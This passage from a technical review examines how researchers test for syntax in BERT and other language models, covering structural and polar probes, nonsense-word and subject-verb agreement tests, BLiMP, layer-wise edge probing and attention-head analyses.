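Researchers had been building parsers, programs that work out a sentence's tree, long before the structural probe. Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser*, asked whether the new method had any advantage over an old one. Their parser used the same matrix B and the same distances as the probe, so it was no more complex. Only the training penalty was different:

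penalty = total distance along the correct tree − total distance along the minimum spanning tree

If the spanning tree is the correct one, the penalty is zero. If "was" is closer to "store" than to "chef", the correct tree has a larger total than the spanning tree, and training adjusts B to reduce the difference.

Hall Maudslay and colleagues compared the parser with the structural probe on the last layer of a multilingual BERT. The parser had the higher UUAS in seven of nine languages, by 11.1 points in English, but the structural probe had the higher distance correlation in all nine.

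This is largely what one would expect from the two penalties. An eleven-word sentence has 55 pairs of words, of which only ten are edges. The structural probe has to fit all 55 distances, but UUAS depends only on which links end up in the spanning tree. The parser only needs to place the right words close enough together. When Hall Maudslay and colleagues recomputed all the distances from each method's predicted tree, the difference in distance correlation almost disappeared.

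They concluded that probes need no special design, and tentatively recommended UUAS because researchers understand it better. Hewitt and Manning had already written that other probes would parse more accurately, and that theirs tested a "strict notion" in which every pair of words has the right distance. The parser's results don't refute that hypothesis, but they undermine the structural probe's UUAS as a measure of how much syntax BERT encodes, because an equally simple method can recover considerably more.

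Both methods learn from annotated trees, so some of the structure they find may come from the annotation. *Perturbed Masking* (2020) extracted trees from BERT without training a probe. These trees scored 12.2 UUAS points above a baseline that links each word to the next, so at least some of the structure does not depend on a trained probe.

### Sentences made of nonsense words

A probe might also find the right links from the words' meanings. Chefs run and dogs chase cats, so a vector that identifies these words gives clues about which of them are linked. To remove such clues, *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (Hall Maudslay and Cotterell, 2021) replaced words in a collection of English web text with invented ones like those in Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky". Each invented word had the same part of speech as the word it replaced, and the grammatical words stayed, so the tree did not change.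 The chef sentence might become "The plonth who ran to the smeck was out of brole".

They trained both kinds of probe on ordinary sentences and tested them on the invented ones, using the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. The parser, which they called the perceptron probe, lost an average of 15.4 UUAS points across the three models. On BERT, it still scored 20.4 points above a baseline built from static vectors and word positions.

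The structural probe was scored by distance correlation. On ordinary sentences, BERT scored 0.078 higher than a baseline that assigns the same typical tree to every sentence of a given length. On nonsense sentences, its lead fell by 53%, to 0.037. RoBERTa's lead fell by 77%, and GPT-2 scored slightly below a baseline that links each word to its neighbours.

The probes had therefore relied partly on meaning, at least in the ordinary sentences they learned from. What this implies about BERT is less clear. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell pointed out that the fault might lie with the probes, which had never seen nonsense words in training. The researchers had too few invented words to train new probes. BERT also has to build its vectors for such words from unfamiliar combinations of word pieces, which could distort the vectors even if BERT handles the grammar well. Still, word meanings alone don't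 easily explain the perceptron probe's remaining lead.

### Other annotation schemes and languages

A UUAS depends on the scheme used to draw the trees. In "ran to the store", Universal Dependencies attaches "store" to "ran" and "to" to "store", whereas its variant SUD attaches "to" to "ran" and "store" to "to". *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022) reports that Kulmizev and colleagues compared the two schemes in 2020 and found that the structural probe did better with Universal Dependencies in most languages, for both BERT and ELMo.

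The two schemes produce trees of different shapes, and some shapes may be easier for the probe to recover. A difference in scores is therefore not enough to conclude that BERT's representations fit one theory of grammar better. Hewitt and Manning had hoped to avoid disputes between theories by predicting distances, because a model could then differ from the annotation in details while keeping roughly the same overall structure. The distance correlation allows for such differences to some extent, but UUAS counts every one as an error.

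Chi, Hewitt and Manning applied the probe to multilingual BERT in 2020 and, according to the same 2022 work, found that a single matrix could recover tree distances in all the languages they tested. For one matrix to work for all of them, multilingual BERT must encode the structure in similar directions across languages, although nobody gave it trees or told it which constructions correspond. Universal Dependencies makes the trees more alike because it tries to annotate every language by the same principles, but this could not produce the result by itself.

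However, a BERT model's geometry can represent syntax trees much better than it does after pretraining alone. In *75 Languages, 1 Model* (2019), the structural probe scored 65.5 on English web text with multilingual BERT, and 79.7 after the model was trained further on annotated trees from the same collection.

### Adding the type and direction of relations

The distance probe's trees have no labels or directions, so "the cat chases the mouse" and "the mouse chases the cat" get the same tree, with both nouns linked to the verb. Leaving out this information also makes the probe's task relatively easy. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell noted that five words can form only 125 such trees, but just over a billion with labels and directions.

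*A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2024) proposed that the direction from one word to another encodes their relation. In the example above, the step from "chase" to "dogs" is (1, 0) and the step to "cats" is (0, 1). If subjects always lie in the first direction from their verb and objects in the second, the geometry shows who chases whom.

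Their polar probe trains one matrix on two goals together. The first is the structural probe's distance penalty. The second compares pairs of edges by the cosine of the angle between them, which should be 1 if the relations are of the same type and 0 if they differ:

penalty = average of (cos(Bs, Bs′) − [1 if same type, otherwise 0])²

Here s and s′ are each the difference between the vectors of two linked words. To classify a new edge, the probe compares its difference vector with the average direction for each type of edge. The sign of the cosine indicates which word is the head.

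The polar probe can't exactly represent both the distance between words in the tree and the type of relation between them. In "big red dog", both adjectives have the same relation to "dog". If both edges have length 1 and point the same way, "big" and "red" have the same position, though they are two edges apart in the tree. This conflict seems to matter little in practice, since the polar probe's UUAS was about the same as the structural probe's.

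Diego-Simón and colleagues measured how reliably edges of the same type pointed in more similar directions than edges of different types, on a scale where 50% is chance. The polar probe reached 95%, the structural probe 74%, and a polar probe on an untrained network 50%. The raw vectors reached 80% without a probe, probably because nouns, verbs and other parts of speech already form clusters. Some of the information about relations may therefore be information about word classes.

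The polar probe got 70.2% of edges right on the larger BERT when the score required the right link, direction and type. It did worse on two much larger decoders, Llama 2 (62.9%) and Mistral (60.6%). All the tests were on English, and the probe still learned from annotated examples.

### Distance, depth and the choice of words

Average scores can hide systematic errors because short, easy edges are so common in ordinary text. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, August 2025) tested the structural and polar probes on the larger BERT, Llama 2 and Mistral. It examined three possible sources of error: the number of places between two linked words, their depth in the tree, and their surprisal, which is higher when a word is harder to predict from its context.

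Accuracy fell as words got further apart or deeper in the tree. For the deepest edges, the probes did about as well as the raw vectors. Surprisal made almost no difference. This need not conflict with the Jabberwocky results, because unexpected real words still have meanings and familiar vectors, which invented words lack.

Depth and distance often go together, so Diego-Simón and colleagues also generated 80,000 sentences to separate them. Adding adverbs, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves", pushes the subject away from the verb without adding another noun. A separation of three words lowered accuracy by about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Distance mattered more than depth, since in sentences such as "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves", the probes recovered the link between the innermost subject and verb, which are deepest in the tree but next to each other,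 more often than the outer links.

A single intervening noun could also mislead the probes. In "The mouse by the cat moves", they tended to link "moves" to both nouns, and wrong trees outnumbered right ones. The problem was less severe on BERT than on the decoders, and worse when the two nouns were both singular or both plural, presumably because the verb's form then didn't show which noun was its subject. The Stanford NLP Group's post had shown a more encouraging result, in which a singular subject stayed close to its verb despite several nouns in between. But those nouns were all plural, so they differed in number from the subject, which is the easier case, and the post showed only four sentences.

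Diego-Simón and colleagues gave several possible explanations. Most edges in the training data join neighbouring words, which may bias the probes towards short links. The models may also encode long links poorly, or in a way that no linear map can recover. The tests can't distinguish between these explanations. Training the probes on more long and deep links would help, as the researchers suggested.

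Vigneaux and colleagues broke UUAS down by grammatical relation. The smaller BERT did very well on fixed expressions and on the auxiliary verbs of passives, and worst on adverbial clauses such as "because I forgot them". Frequency does not explain the gap, as the treebank contains similar numbers of passive auxiliaries and adverbial clauses. Distance explains part of it, but the variety of words that can serve as the head matters too. They measured this variety with a form of entropy that takes similarity into account:

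H = −Σₓ p(x) log₂ Σ_y Z(x, y) p(y)

where p(x) is the share of a relation's heads that are the word x, and Z(x, y) is the similarity of two words, from 0 to 1. If a relation had only two equally common heads, "eat" and "devour", with a similarity of 0.8, its entropy would be 0.15 bits. With two entirely dissimilar heads, it would be 1 bit.

Together, the average distance, its spread and the variety of heads accounted for 74% of the variation between relations. Among relations with the same distances, each extra bit of variety in the heads went with a loss of about eight percentage points. If BERT encoded "adverbial clause of" the same way for every verb, the choice of verb should not matter. Vigneaux and colleagues took the result to measure how far the models fall short of abstract syntax. However, a probe with one matrix for all words might perform worse on varied heads even if the model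 did not.

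## Subject-verb agreement and other tests of grammar

Behavioural tests of grammar, such as the choice between "was" and "were" in the sentence about the chef, need no probe. Researchers usually build them from minimal pairs, two sentences that differ in one respect, only one of which is acceptable. Kulmizev and Nivre give the classic example in *Schrödinger's Tree* (2021), a critical review of research on syntax in language models. With "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" and the same sentence with "is", the model passes if

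P(are | the keys to the cabinet) > P(is | the keys to the cabinet)

In this purely behavioural sense, a model is grammatically competent at a construction if it reliably gives the acceptable sentence a higher probability than the unacceptable one. The acceptable word doesn't have to be the model's top prediction, and in strange sentences it rarely is.

### Why agreement became the standard test

*Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, 2016) tests agreement because the rule depends on the sentence's structure. In "the keys to the cabinet are", the syntax tree links "are" directly to "keys", although "cabinet" is the nearest noun. Linguists call "cabinet" an attractor because it comes between the subject and the verb and differs from the subject in number. People sometimes make mistakes with attractors too. Any number of words can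 separate a subject from its verb, so a model that looks only at the last few words will sometimes fail. Test sentences are also easy to collect, since any sentence with a present-tense verb will do and the original verb is the correct answer.

Linzen and colleagues took about 1.35 million such sentences from Wikipedia and trained a small LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, to predict whether the next verb would be singular or plural. It was wrong 0.83% of the time. But a version that received only the common nouns, in order, was wrong only 4.2% of the time, so most ordinary sentences hardly test syntax. The gap was much wider on sentences with four attractors, where the full network was wrong 17.6% of the time and the noun-only versions up to 84%.

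A network trained only to predict the next word did worse than chance on the hardest sentences. A much larger one from Google made errors on 28.5% of sentences with a single attractor, a noun between the subject and verb that differs from the subject in number. Linzen and colleagues concluded that word prediction was not enough to teach a network agreement. That would have been a bad sign for BERT, which was also trained mainly to predict words.

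Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018) contradicted this in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*. Their LSTM was also trained only to predict words, but on the same test it did nearly as well as the network trained on agreement. They credited careful tuning but did not establish which differences mattered.

Gulordava and colleagues also made the test harder by replacing every content word with a random one of the same part of speech and grammatical form. Without this change, a network could choose "bark" in "dogs in the neighbourhood often bark" because dogs bark and neighbourhoods don't, without identifying which noun is the subject. "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". Unlike the invented words in the Jabberwocky experiment, the replacements are real words that the network saw in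 its training data.

| Language | Original sentences (% correct) | Nonsense sentences (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Italian | 92.1 | 85.5 |
| English | 81.0 | 74.1 |
| Hebrew | 94.7 | 80.8 |
| Russian | 96.1 | 88.8 |

Italian speakers scored 94.5% on the original Italian sentences and 88.4% on the nonsense ones, a drop about as large as the network's. The English figures are less reliable because they come from only 41 original sentences and two constructions.

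### Adapting the test to BERT

These networks read from left to right, so the researcher can stop just before the verb and compare the scores for its singular and plural forms. BERT needs the words on both sides of the verb, so Goldberg (2019), in *Assessing BERT's Syntactic Abilities*, gave it the whole sentence with only the verb masked. For "the game that the guard hates ___ bad", he compared BERT's scores for "is" and "are".

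The words after the blank can reveal the answer. In "the keys ___ old tools", for example, the plural "tools" suggests "are". Goldberg therefore dropped items with "is" or "are" from the two test sets based on real text. BERT also can't fill a single blank with a verb that its vocabulary splits into pieces, so he dropped items with those verbs too. This removed 23,368 of the 152,300 pairs in a third test set, which Marvin and Linzen had built from templates in 2018.

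On Linzen and colleagues' sentences, BERT was right 96% or 97% of the time, whether there was one attractor or four. On the English nonsense sentences, the smaller BERT scored 83% and the larger 80%, compared with 74% for the LSTM. These were some of the results on the template sentences:

| Construction | Smaller BERT (%) | LSTM (%) | People (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple sentence | 100 | 94 | 96 |
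| Verb in a clause after "knows", "says" etc. | 83 | 99 | 93 |
| Across a prepositional phrase | 85 | 57 | 85 |
| Across a relative clause with its own subject | 89 | 50 | 85 |
| Inside such a relative clause | 95 | 84 | 78 |

Goldberg had expected BERT to do worse than recurrent networks, since it represents word order only through position vectors. He warned that the scores are not strictly comparable, because BERT had more training text, had access to the rest of the sentence and was tested on somewhat different items. Even so, BERT's lead on agreement across relative clauses is large, and the LSTM scored no better than chance there.

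Choosing between two forms of one verb is also a fairly lenient test, because a model could prefer "are" to "is" and still favour many other singular verbs. In *Does BERT agree?* (2019), Bacon and Regier instead considered every word of the right part of speech, an average of 1,468 candidates per item. They covered 26 languages. According to *Evaluating German Transformer Language Models with Syntactic Agreement Tests* (2020), they found that BERT's accuracy fell as distractors and distance increased.

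### Frequent verbs and familiar phrases

BERT might also have scored well simply because it had learned which words tend to occur together and which verb forms are common. Wei, Garrette and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers* by training their own BERT models on Wikipedia, so that they knew how often each word had appeared in the training data.

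BERT learned something about subject-verb agreement that carries over to new pairs of subjects and verbs. In natural sentences, its error rate was 3.3% for pairs it had seen and 8.8% for new ones. In nonsense sentences, the rates were 15.6% and 17.6%. If it had only memorised pairs, it would have had to guess on the new ones and would have got half of them wrong.

But BERT's accuracy depended heavily on how common each verb form was in the training text. "Combat" occurs there 102 times as often as "combats", partly because it is also a noun, so BERT could choose "combat" even after a singular subject. In nonsense sentences, BERT was wrong 2.2% of the time when the correct form was at least 16 times as common as the wrong one, and 62.5% of the time when the wrong form was at least 16 times as common.

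Common verbs might also be easier for other reasons, so Wei and colleagues controlled the frequencies. They removed every sentence containing any of 60 chosen verbs, put back a set number of those sentences and trained new models. When a verb's singular and plural forms were equally common, the models made fewer errors as both forms became more frequent. When the researchers kept the correct form's frequency fixed and made the other form more common, the models made more errors.

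Probes suggested different causes for the two effects. With rare verbs, a probe could still predict from the vector at the blank whether the sentence needed a singular or plural verb, but often couldn't predict the verb's own number from its vector. BERT may therefore have learned the rule but not whether the verb was singular or plural. It needed between 10 and 100 examples of a verb to learn this, although a single sentence such as "All of the dogs dax" is enough in principle to show that "dax" is plural. When one form was much more common than the other, the probe could identify the rarer form's number, but BERT still chose the common form. Wei and colleagues could not tell whether frequency had overridden the rule or BERT had no rule in those cases.

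In *Does BERT really agree?*, Lasri, Lenci and Poibeau (2022) filled Marvin and Linzen's templates with random words, making 10,000 nonsense sentences for each template. BERT did well on most templates without an attractor, such as "The window fails". With an attractor, such as "origins" in "The gift in the origins reflects", its accuracy fell close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Lasri and colleagues then replaced one word at a time in real Wikipedia sentences. Changing the subject had little effect, but changing the verb or the words just before it often lowered BERT's accuracy much more, even when those preceding words belonged to a separate clause and should have been irrelevant. They concluded that BERT relies partly on particular word sequences, some of which it may have memorised.

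This seems to conflict with Goldberg's result, since the smaller BERT got 81% of the nonsense sentences with one attractor right in his test. But there were only 63 of these, and some of the English nonsense sentences contain a second clue. In "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds", a model can match "finds" to the singular verb "stays", whereas in "The gift in the origins reflects", only the subject shows that the verb should be singular. Lasri and colleagues' result is the stronger evidence about attractors, though they did not test people on their sentences, and people also make more mistakes with nonsense.

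### What agreement shows about hierarchical structure

A model that correctly chooses "are" in "the keys to the cabinet are" could be matching the verb to the first noun rather than the nearest. "The mouse that the cats chase runs" helps to rule out both shortcuts, because the nearest noun gives the wrong form for "runs" and the first noun gives the wrong form for "chase". The smaller BERT scored 89% on verbs in the position of "runs" and 95% on verbs in the position of "chase". A rule that always picks the first noun, or always the nearest, could not achieve both scores.

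However, a model could learn a separate pattern for each common type of clause. The word "that" followed by a noun is a good clue that the next verb belongs to the noun. In Linzen and colleagues' experiment, the network trained on agreement got 9.9% of sentences wrong when a word like "that" introduced the relative clause, and 25% when nothing did. A model with a set of such patterns would get most ordinary sentences right without representing a full tree. It would probably fail on unfamiliar words or more deeply nested clauses, and Lasri and colleagues' results fit this account better than a fully general rule.

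Kulmizev and Nivre add that agreement differs from syntactic structure. Languages mark structure with agreement, word order, case endings and words such as "from". English shows who chased whom mostly by word order and Finnish by case endings, though linguists usually assign the English and Finnish sentences a similar structure. A model could master one of these devices and not another. "She saw the man with the telescope" has two structures, depending on who has the telescope, but the verb is the same in both.

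Agreement therefore tests only a small part of the tree. In the sentence about the chef, the form of "was" depends on one edge out of ten. A high score is good evidence that BERT usually finds a verb's subject in ordinary English, but it provides little evidence about the other nine edges.

### BLiMP

*BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) extended the method to much more of English grammar. The benchmark has 67 sets of 1,000 minimal pairs, grouped into twelve categories. One category covers words such as "ever", which need a negation or something similar ("The truck has clearly tipped over" against "The truck has ever tipped over"). Another covers islands, parts of a sentence from which a question word can't move ("Which bikes is John fixing?" against "Which is John fixing bikes?"). The two sentences in a pair have the same number of vocabulary entries and differ in at most one,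 so differences in their overall probability should mostly reflect grammar.

GPT-2, the best of the four models tested, scored 81.5% overall, compared with 88.6% for individual people. It did slightly better than people on whether reflexive pronouns such as "themselves" match the words they refer to (99.6% against 97.5%), but worse on islands (70.6% against 84.9%).

A program generated the sentences from templates. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) objects that many are implausible and that their structures vary too little. Warstadt and colleagues had acknowledged that the sentences were occasionally odd, as in "Sam ran around some glaciers", but argued that the comparison is fair because both sentences in a pair are equally odd. This answers the complaint about implausibility better than the one about variety, because a model that has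 learned one template's pattern can get many of the template's 1,000 pairs right.

### A review of 337 studies

Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026) reviewed the later evidence in *The Grammar of Transformers*. They searched Google Scholar, followed citations to and from six earlier reviews, and found 636 candidate articles published by the end of July 2025. They excluded articles on recurrent networks or encoder-decoder models, and articles without experiments on syntax. The remaining 337 articles contained 3,074 results, which they classified by model, language, grammatical phenomenon and method, mostly by hand.

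Twenty-five of the articles reported BLiMP scores, eleven of them by category. The median score was above 85% for every type of agreement. It was below 75% for islands, quantifiers, words like "ever", pronoun reference, and two categories that test which constructions verbs and other predicates can appear in. Graichen and colleagues concluded that models are better at formal syntax than at phenomena that involve both syntax and meaning. Some of these classifications are debatable, though, since BLiMP describes islands as a restriction on syntactic environments.

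The medians also combine very different models. Larger models and those trained on more text generally scored higher, and bidirectional models such as BERT tended to beat decoders. A model that did well in one category usually did well in the others. The best model matched or beat people in seven of eleven categories, but the human scores are averages for individual raters. The majority vote of twenty raters agreed with BLiMP's labels 96.4% of the time, which is a much harder standard to match.

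Apart from benchmarks, the review covered 1,557 accuracy scores from 76 studies in 113 languages. Its statistical model grouped languages by how many digital resources they have, and accuracy was about seven percentage points higher at each successive level. Agreement was again easier than average, while tests of hierarchical structure were harder, even though the review counts them as formal syntax. Graichen and colleagues suspect that this category mixes very different tests, but the result is another reason not to treat a good agreement score as a measure of hierarchical structure in general. The agreement result also rests mostly on one study, which supplied 77% of the scores.

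The literature is also narrow. Of the articles, 69% tested only English and 91% included it. BERT alone accounted for 30% of all results, and BERT and its variants together accounted for 58%. This seriously weakens claims about language models or languages in general, but is less of a problem for claims about how BERT handled English.

Graichen and colleagues also found that researchers reported syntactic knowledge in 85% of the studies that used probes and 79% of those that examined internal mechanisms. These figures rely on each study's own conclusions, and Graichen and colleagues warn that positive findings are more likely to be published. They still conclude that the models encode a non-trivial amount of syntax. The BLiMP scores are more direct evidence for this, since all but eight of 368 were above the baseline, but they may also have been selectively reported.

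Probes succeeded at similar rates across phenomena, but the models' behaviour varied a lot, so a probe's success is a poor guide to behaviour. By the review's count, only 19% of studies used interventions.

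## Layers and attention heads as places where grammar is found

Peters and colleagues concluded from ELMo's two layers that a network encodes syntax in its lower layers and meaning in its higher ones. BERT has 12 or 24 layers, so researchers could look for a finer ordering. They also looked for grammar in single attention heads. The smaller BERT has 144 of them.

### Edge probing

Comparing layers requires tests that work the same way for many kinds of linguistic information. Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019) designed such tests, called edge probing, in *What Do You Learn from Context?*. Each item marks one or two stretches of a sentence, and the probe has to predict a label for them using only the vectors of the marked words. Given the vectors for "chef" and "was" from the chef sentence, for example, it should predict "subject", and any information it needs about the other nine words must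 already be in those two vectors.

The eight tasks run from parts of speech to questions of meaning. Semantic role labelling asks who did what, so that in "Mary pushed John" Mary is the pusher. Proto-role labelling asks about finer properties, such as whether the pusher was aware of pushing. Coreference asks whether two expressions refer to the same thing. The scores below are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and combine how many of the probe's labels are right with how many of the right labels it finds. They compare the larger BERT's static input vectors with a mixture of all its layers:

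| Task | Static input vectors | All layers |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 88.1 | 96.9 |
| Types of phrase | 69.0 | 87.0 |
| Dependency relations | 80.2 | 95.4 |
| Types of named entity | 91.8 | 96.5 |
| Semantic roles | 76.5 | 92.3 |
| Coreference | 75.7 | 91.4 |
| Proto-roles (news text) | 79.6 | 85.8 |
| Coreference, hard cases | 53.0 | 61.4 |

Context helped least with proto-roles and named entities, though for entities there was little room to improve on the static vectors. Even within semantic roles, BERT's layers added 18 points for the core roles, which are closely tied to syntax, and 10 for others such as purpose and cause. The hard coreference cases are sentences such as "Characters entertain audiences because they want people to be happy", where grammar alone doesn't determine who "they" are. The score of 61.4 on these cases has a margin of error of about six points.

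Much of the useful context was close by. Tenney and colleagues found that letting a probe on ELMo's static vectors use one neighbouring word on each side closed 72% of the gap to the full model, averaged over the tasks. But on dependency relations, the neighbour-based probes got worse quickly as the distance between the related words grew, while the full ELMo scored only seven points lower with eight tokens in between than with adjacent words.

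### The pipeline and its two measures

Older language software often worked as a pipeline. One program tagged parts of speech, the next parsed the sentence, and later ones worked out semantic roles and coreference. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) used edge probing to test whether BERT's layers follow the same order.

Their first measure comes from the way the probe combines layers. It receives a weighted sum of a word's vectors from every layer, where layer 0 is the static input:

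h = γ (s₀h₀ + s₁h₁ + … + s_L h_L)

The weights s add up to 1, γ is a scaling factor, and the probe learns all of them along with the task. The "centre of gravity", Σ ℓ·s_ℓ, is the weighted average of the layer numbers. A high value means the probe drew mostly on high layers.

The second measure, the expected layer, estimates how many layers the probe needs. Tenney and colleagues trained a series of probes. The first received only layer 0, the next received layers 0 and 1, and so on to the top. If Δ_ℓ is the improvement in score from adding layer ℓ, then

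expected layer = Σ ℓ·Δ_ℓ / Σ Δ_ℓ

with both sums starting at layer 1. The formula therefore ignores whatever the static vectors can already solve, as well as whatever the full model still gets wrong. Suppose a network has four layers, and two tasks produce these scores:

| Layers available | Task A | Improvement | Task B | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | | 60 | |
| 0–1 | 70 | 10 | 62 | 2 |
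| 0–2 | 78 | 8 | 66 | 4 |
| 0–3 | 80 | 2 | 74 | 8 |
| 0–4 | 80 | 0 | 80 | 6 |

For task A, the expected layer is (1×10 + 2×8 + 3×2 + 4×0) / 20 = 1.6. For task B, it is (1×2 + 2×4 + 3×8 + 4×6) / 20 = 2.9. Both tasks start and end at the same score, but B needs more layers to reach its final score.

In the larger BERT, parts of speech came first by both measures, followed by phrase types, dependency relations, semantic roles and coreference. The order was generally the same in the smaller BERT. Syntactic tasks tended to depend on a few layers, whereas the weights for proto-roles and for relations such as cause and effect were nearly uniform across layers.

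The measures agree much more on the order in which tasks are solved than on the layers where this happens. For many tasks, most of the improvement came in the first seven layers, but the mixing weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attribute the early improvement to easy examples that a probe can predict from shallow statistics. Where a task is "solved" therefore depends on whether we look at performance on typical examples or at the layers a probe weights most heavily.

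Individual sentences did not always follow the order. For "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", probes on the lower layers of the smaller BERT labelled "toronto" as a place. Probes on higher layers identified it as the thing that got "smoked", and then as an organisation, the sports team. In a strict pipeline, a later stage would not change the entity type. Tenney and colleagues chose such examples from sentences where the probes' predictions fluctuated, so the examples show that revision happens but not how often.

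### Objections to the pipeline

*Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* (Niu, Lu and Penn, 2022) re-examined these experiments, along with a similar study by Jawahar and colleagues, and found the evidence for a pipeline inconclusive. Niu and colleagues built a probe that also accounted for a word's position in the sentence, and compared results across random seeds and rounds of training. They found stronger regularities in these factors than in the layers. They argued that depth may be the wrong way to explain how BERT works, though they did not deny that its structure has a linguistic basis.

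The expected layer also has a weakness that more seeds would not fix. It averages over the examples in a dataset, and the tasks differ in more than their level of abstraction. For example, coreference links usually span more words than syntactic ones. If information from distant words takes more layers to arrive, coreference would have a later expected layer even if BERT did not process text in anything like a sequence of stages.

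The rough order also holds beyond English. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) found it in a Dutch BERT and in multilingual BERT, although the most informative layers came earlier in the multilingual model. Its closer analysis of parts of speech showed that the information was more spread out across layers than the best layer's score suggested.

Removing information gives another ranking of layers. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar and colleagues erased parts of speech from one layer at a time. Word prediction for unmasked input suffered most when they were erased from layer 11, although a probe could extract them from every layer with over 80% accuracy. The layer where a probe first finds parts of speech is evidently not always the one where removing them does the most damage. For named entities, the last layers mattered most, which fits the pipeline.

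### How trees take shape across layers

The pipeline study treats syntax as one or two tasks, each with a single average layer. *Derivational Probing* (2025) examines which parts of a syntax tree appear first. It combines the structural probe, which recovers trees from distances between vectors, with the expected layer. At each layer, a probe builds the whole tree from a weighted average of the layers up to that point, and the score is the share of edges in one part of the tree that are correct (the UUAS).

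In "The film received positive reviews from critics", the large-scale structure consists of the verb "received" and the words attached directly to it, such as "film" and "reviews". The small-scale structure consists of the links within phrases, such as the one between "the" and "film". BERT could build the phrases first and join them later, start from the verb and fill in the phrases, or do both at once.

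The study trained and tested its probes on 50,000 single-clause sentences from Wikipedia. In both sizes of BERT and all four sentence patterns, the links around the main verb had the highest expected layer, so BERT appeared to build the trees from the bottom up. In GPT-2, large and small structures emerged at about the same depth.

Distance could explain some of this too. "The" is next to "film", but "received" can be several words from its subject or object, and structural probes recover short links more easily at any layer. A fairer comparison would use links of the same length for both kinds. The reference trees also came from an automatic parser instead of human annotators, though this probably matters less because the sentences were simple.

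*Derivational Probing* then related the timing to subject-verb agreement, using sentences such as "The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid spicy dishes". When the smaller BERT got the agreement wrong, the links around the verb had tended to form too early, before the subject phrase was complete, whereas in the larger BERT's errors they had formed late. The paper suggests that the optimal range of layers lies in between.

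This idea is interesting but has very little data behind it. Out of 1,000 pairs, the smaller BERT failed on 16 and the larger on 17, and the two sets of failures point in opposite directions. In the failures given as examples, such as "The consultants behind the architects avoid spicy dishes", both nouns are plural. Linking the verb to the wrong noun would still give the right form, so a misplaced link does not explain the mistake.

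### What single attention heads track

Attention weights seem to offer a more direct view, because they already link pairs of words. A head turns each word's incoming vector into a query q, a key k and a value v. The weight that word i gives to word j depends on how well i's query matches j's key:

αᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ) / Σₗ exp(qᵢ · kₗ)

Dividing by the sum over all words makes the weights for word i add up to 1. The head's output for word i is the weighted sum of the values, Σⱼ αᵢⱼvⱼ.

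Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, treated each of the 144 attention heads in the smaller BERT as a classifier. For each word, they took the other word with the highest attention weight as the head's prediction and compared it with the dependency tree. This needs no training, so it avoids the risk that a probe has learned the task itself. Their baseline picked the word at a fixed distance, such as one place to the right, using the distance that worked best for each relation.

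| Relation | Best attention head (%) | Best fixed distance (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner ("the" to its noun) | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| Direct object to its verb | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| Passive auxiliary to its verb | 82.5 | 40.5 |
| Possessor to the thing possessed | 80.5 | 47.7 |
| Preposition to its object | 76.3 | 34.6 |
| Noun modifying a noun | 70.4 | 70.2 |
| Subject to its verb | 58.5 | 45.5 |
| All relations | 34.5 | 26.3 |

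The results for determiners and direct objects are striking because nobody trained BERT to find these relations. Picking the best of 144 heads for each relation inflates BERT's scores slightly, but not enough to explain its 47-point lead on direct objects. For nouns that modify other nouns, however, the best head did no better than always choosing the next word.

The figure for subjects is surprisingly low. Choosing the right verb form requires finding the subject, and BERT chose correctly in well over 90% of ordinary sentences in Goldberg's tests, yet no single head linked subjects to verbs reliably. Rogers and colleagues also describe work in which BERT's attention weights were close to uniform, with some sensitivity to distractors, rather than pointing strongly from a word to its related words. BERT may spread the relation over several heads, or pass the subject's number through intermediate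 words.

Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019) reached a similar conclusion in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*. They extracted trees from each head's attention weights by computing the maximum spanning tree, the one with the largest total weight. Some heads tracked particular relations well, but none produced whole trees much better than a trivial baseline.

A combination of attention heads does much better than a single one. Clark and colleagues trained a probe that predicts each word's head in the tree from the weights of all 144 attention heads, in both directions. Its score was the share of words attached to the right head, which is like the UUAS except that direction counts. The weights alone gave 61%. Adding static GloVe vectors raised this to 77%, because they let the probe learn which attention heads to rely on for which words. The same probe on a BERT with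 random weights above the input got 30%, and a network that had only GloVe vectors and the distances between words got 58%.

Clark and colleagues compared their score of 77% with the structural probe's score of about 80 and suggested that BERT's vectors contain little more syntactic information than its attention weights. That conclusion seems hasty, because sixteen of the 77 points came from adding GloVe and the two scores measure different things. The experiment still shows that attention contains a good deal of syntax, spread over many heads.

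One head also did fairly well at coreference. It picked a correct earlier mention 65% of the time, compared with 69% for a set of hand-written rules and 52% for matching the main words of the two expressions.

### Disabling and pruning heads

A head can track a relation without affecting BERT's answers. Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues tested this in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (2019), using versions of the smaller BERT that they had adapted to tasks from the GLUE collection.

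They first sorted the heads' weights into five patterns. Some heads gave most of their weight to the special markers that BERT adds to its input, some to neighbouring words, and some to a mixture of the two. Others spread attention within each of two input sentences. Only the fifth pattern varied with the content of the input and so might reflect grammar or meaning. It made up between 32% and 61% of cases, depending on the task. This is an upper limit on the share of informative heads, because attention can also vary for reasons unrelated to language.

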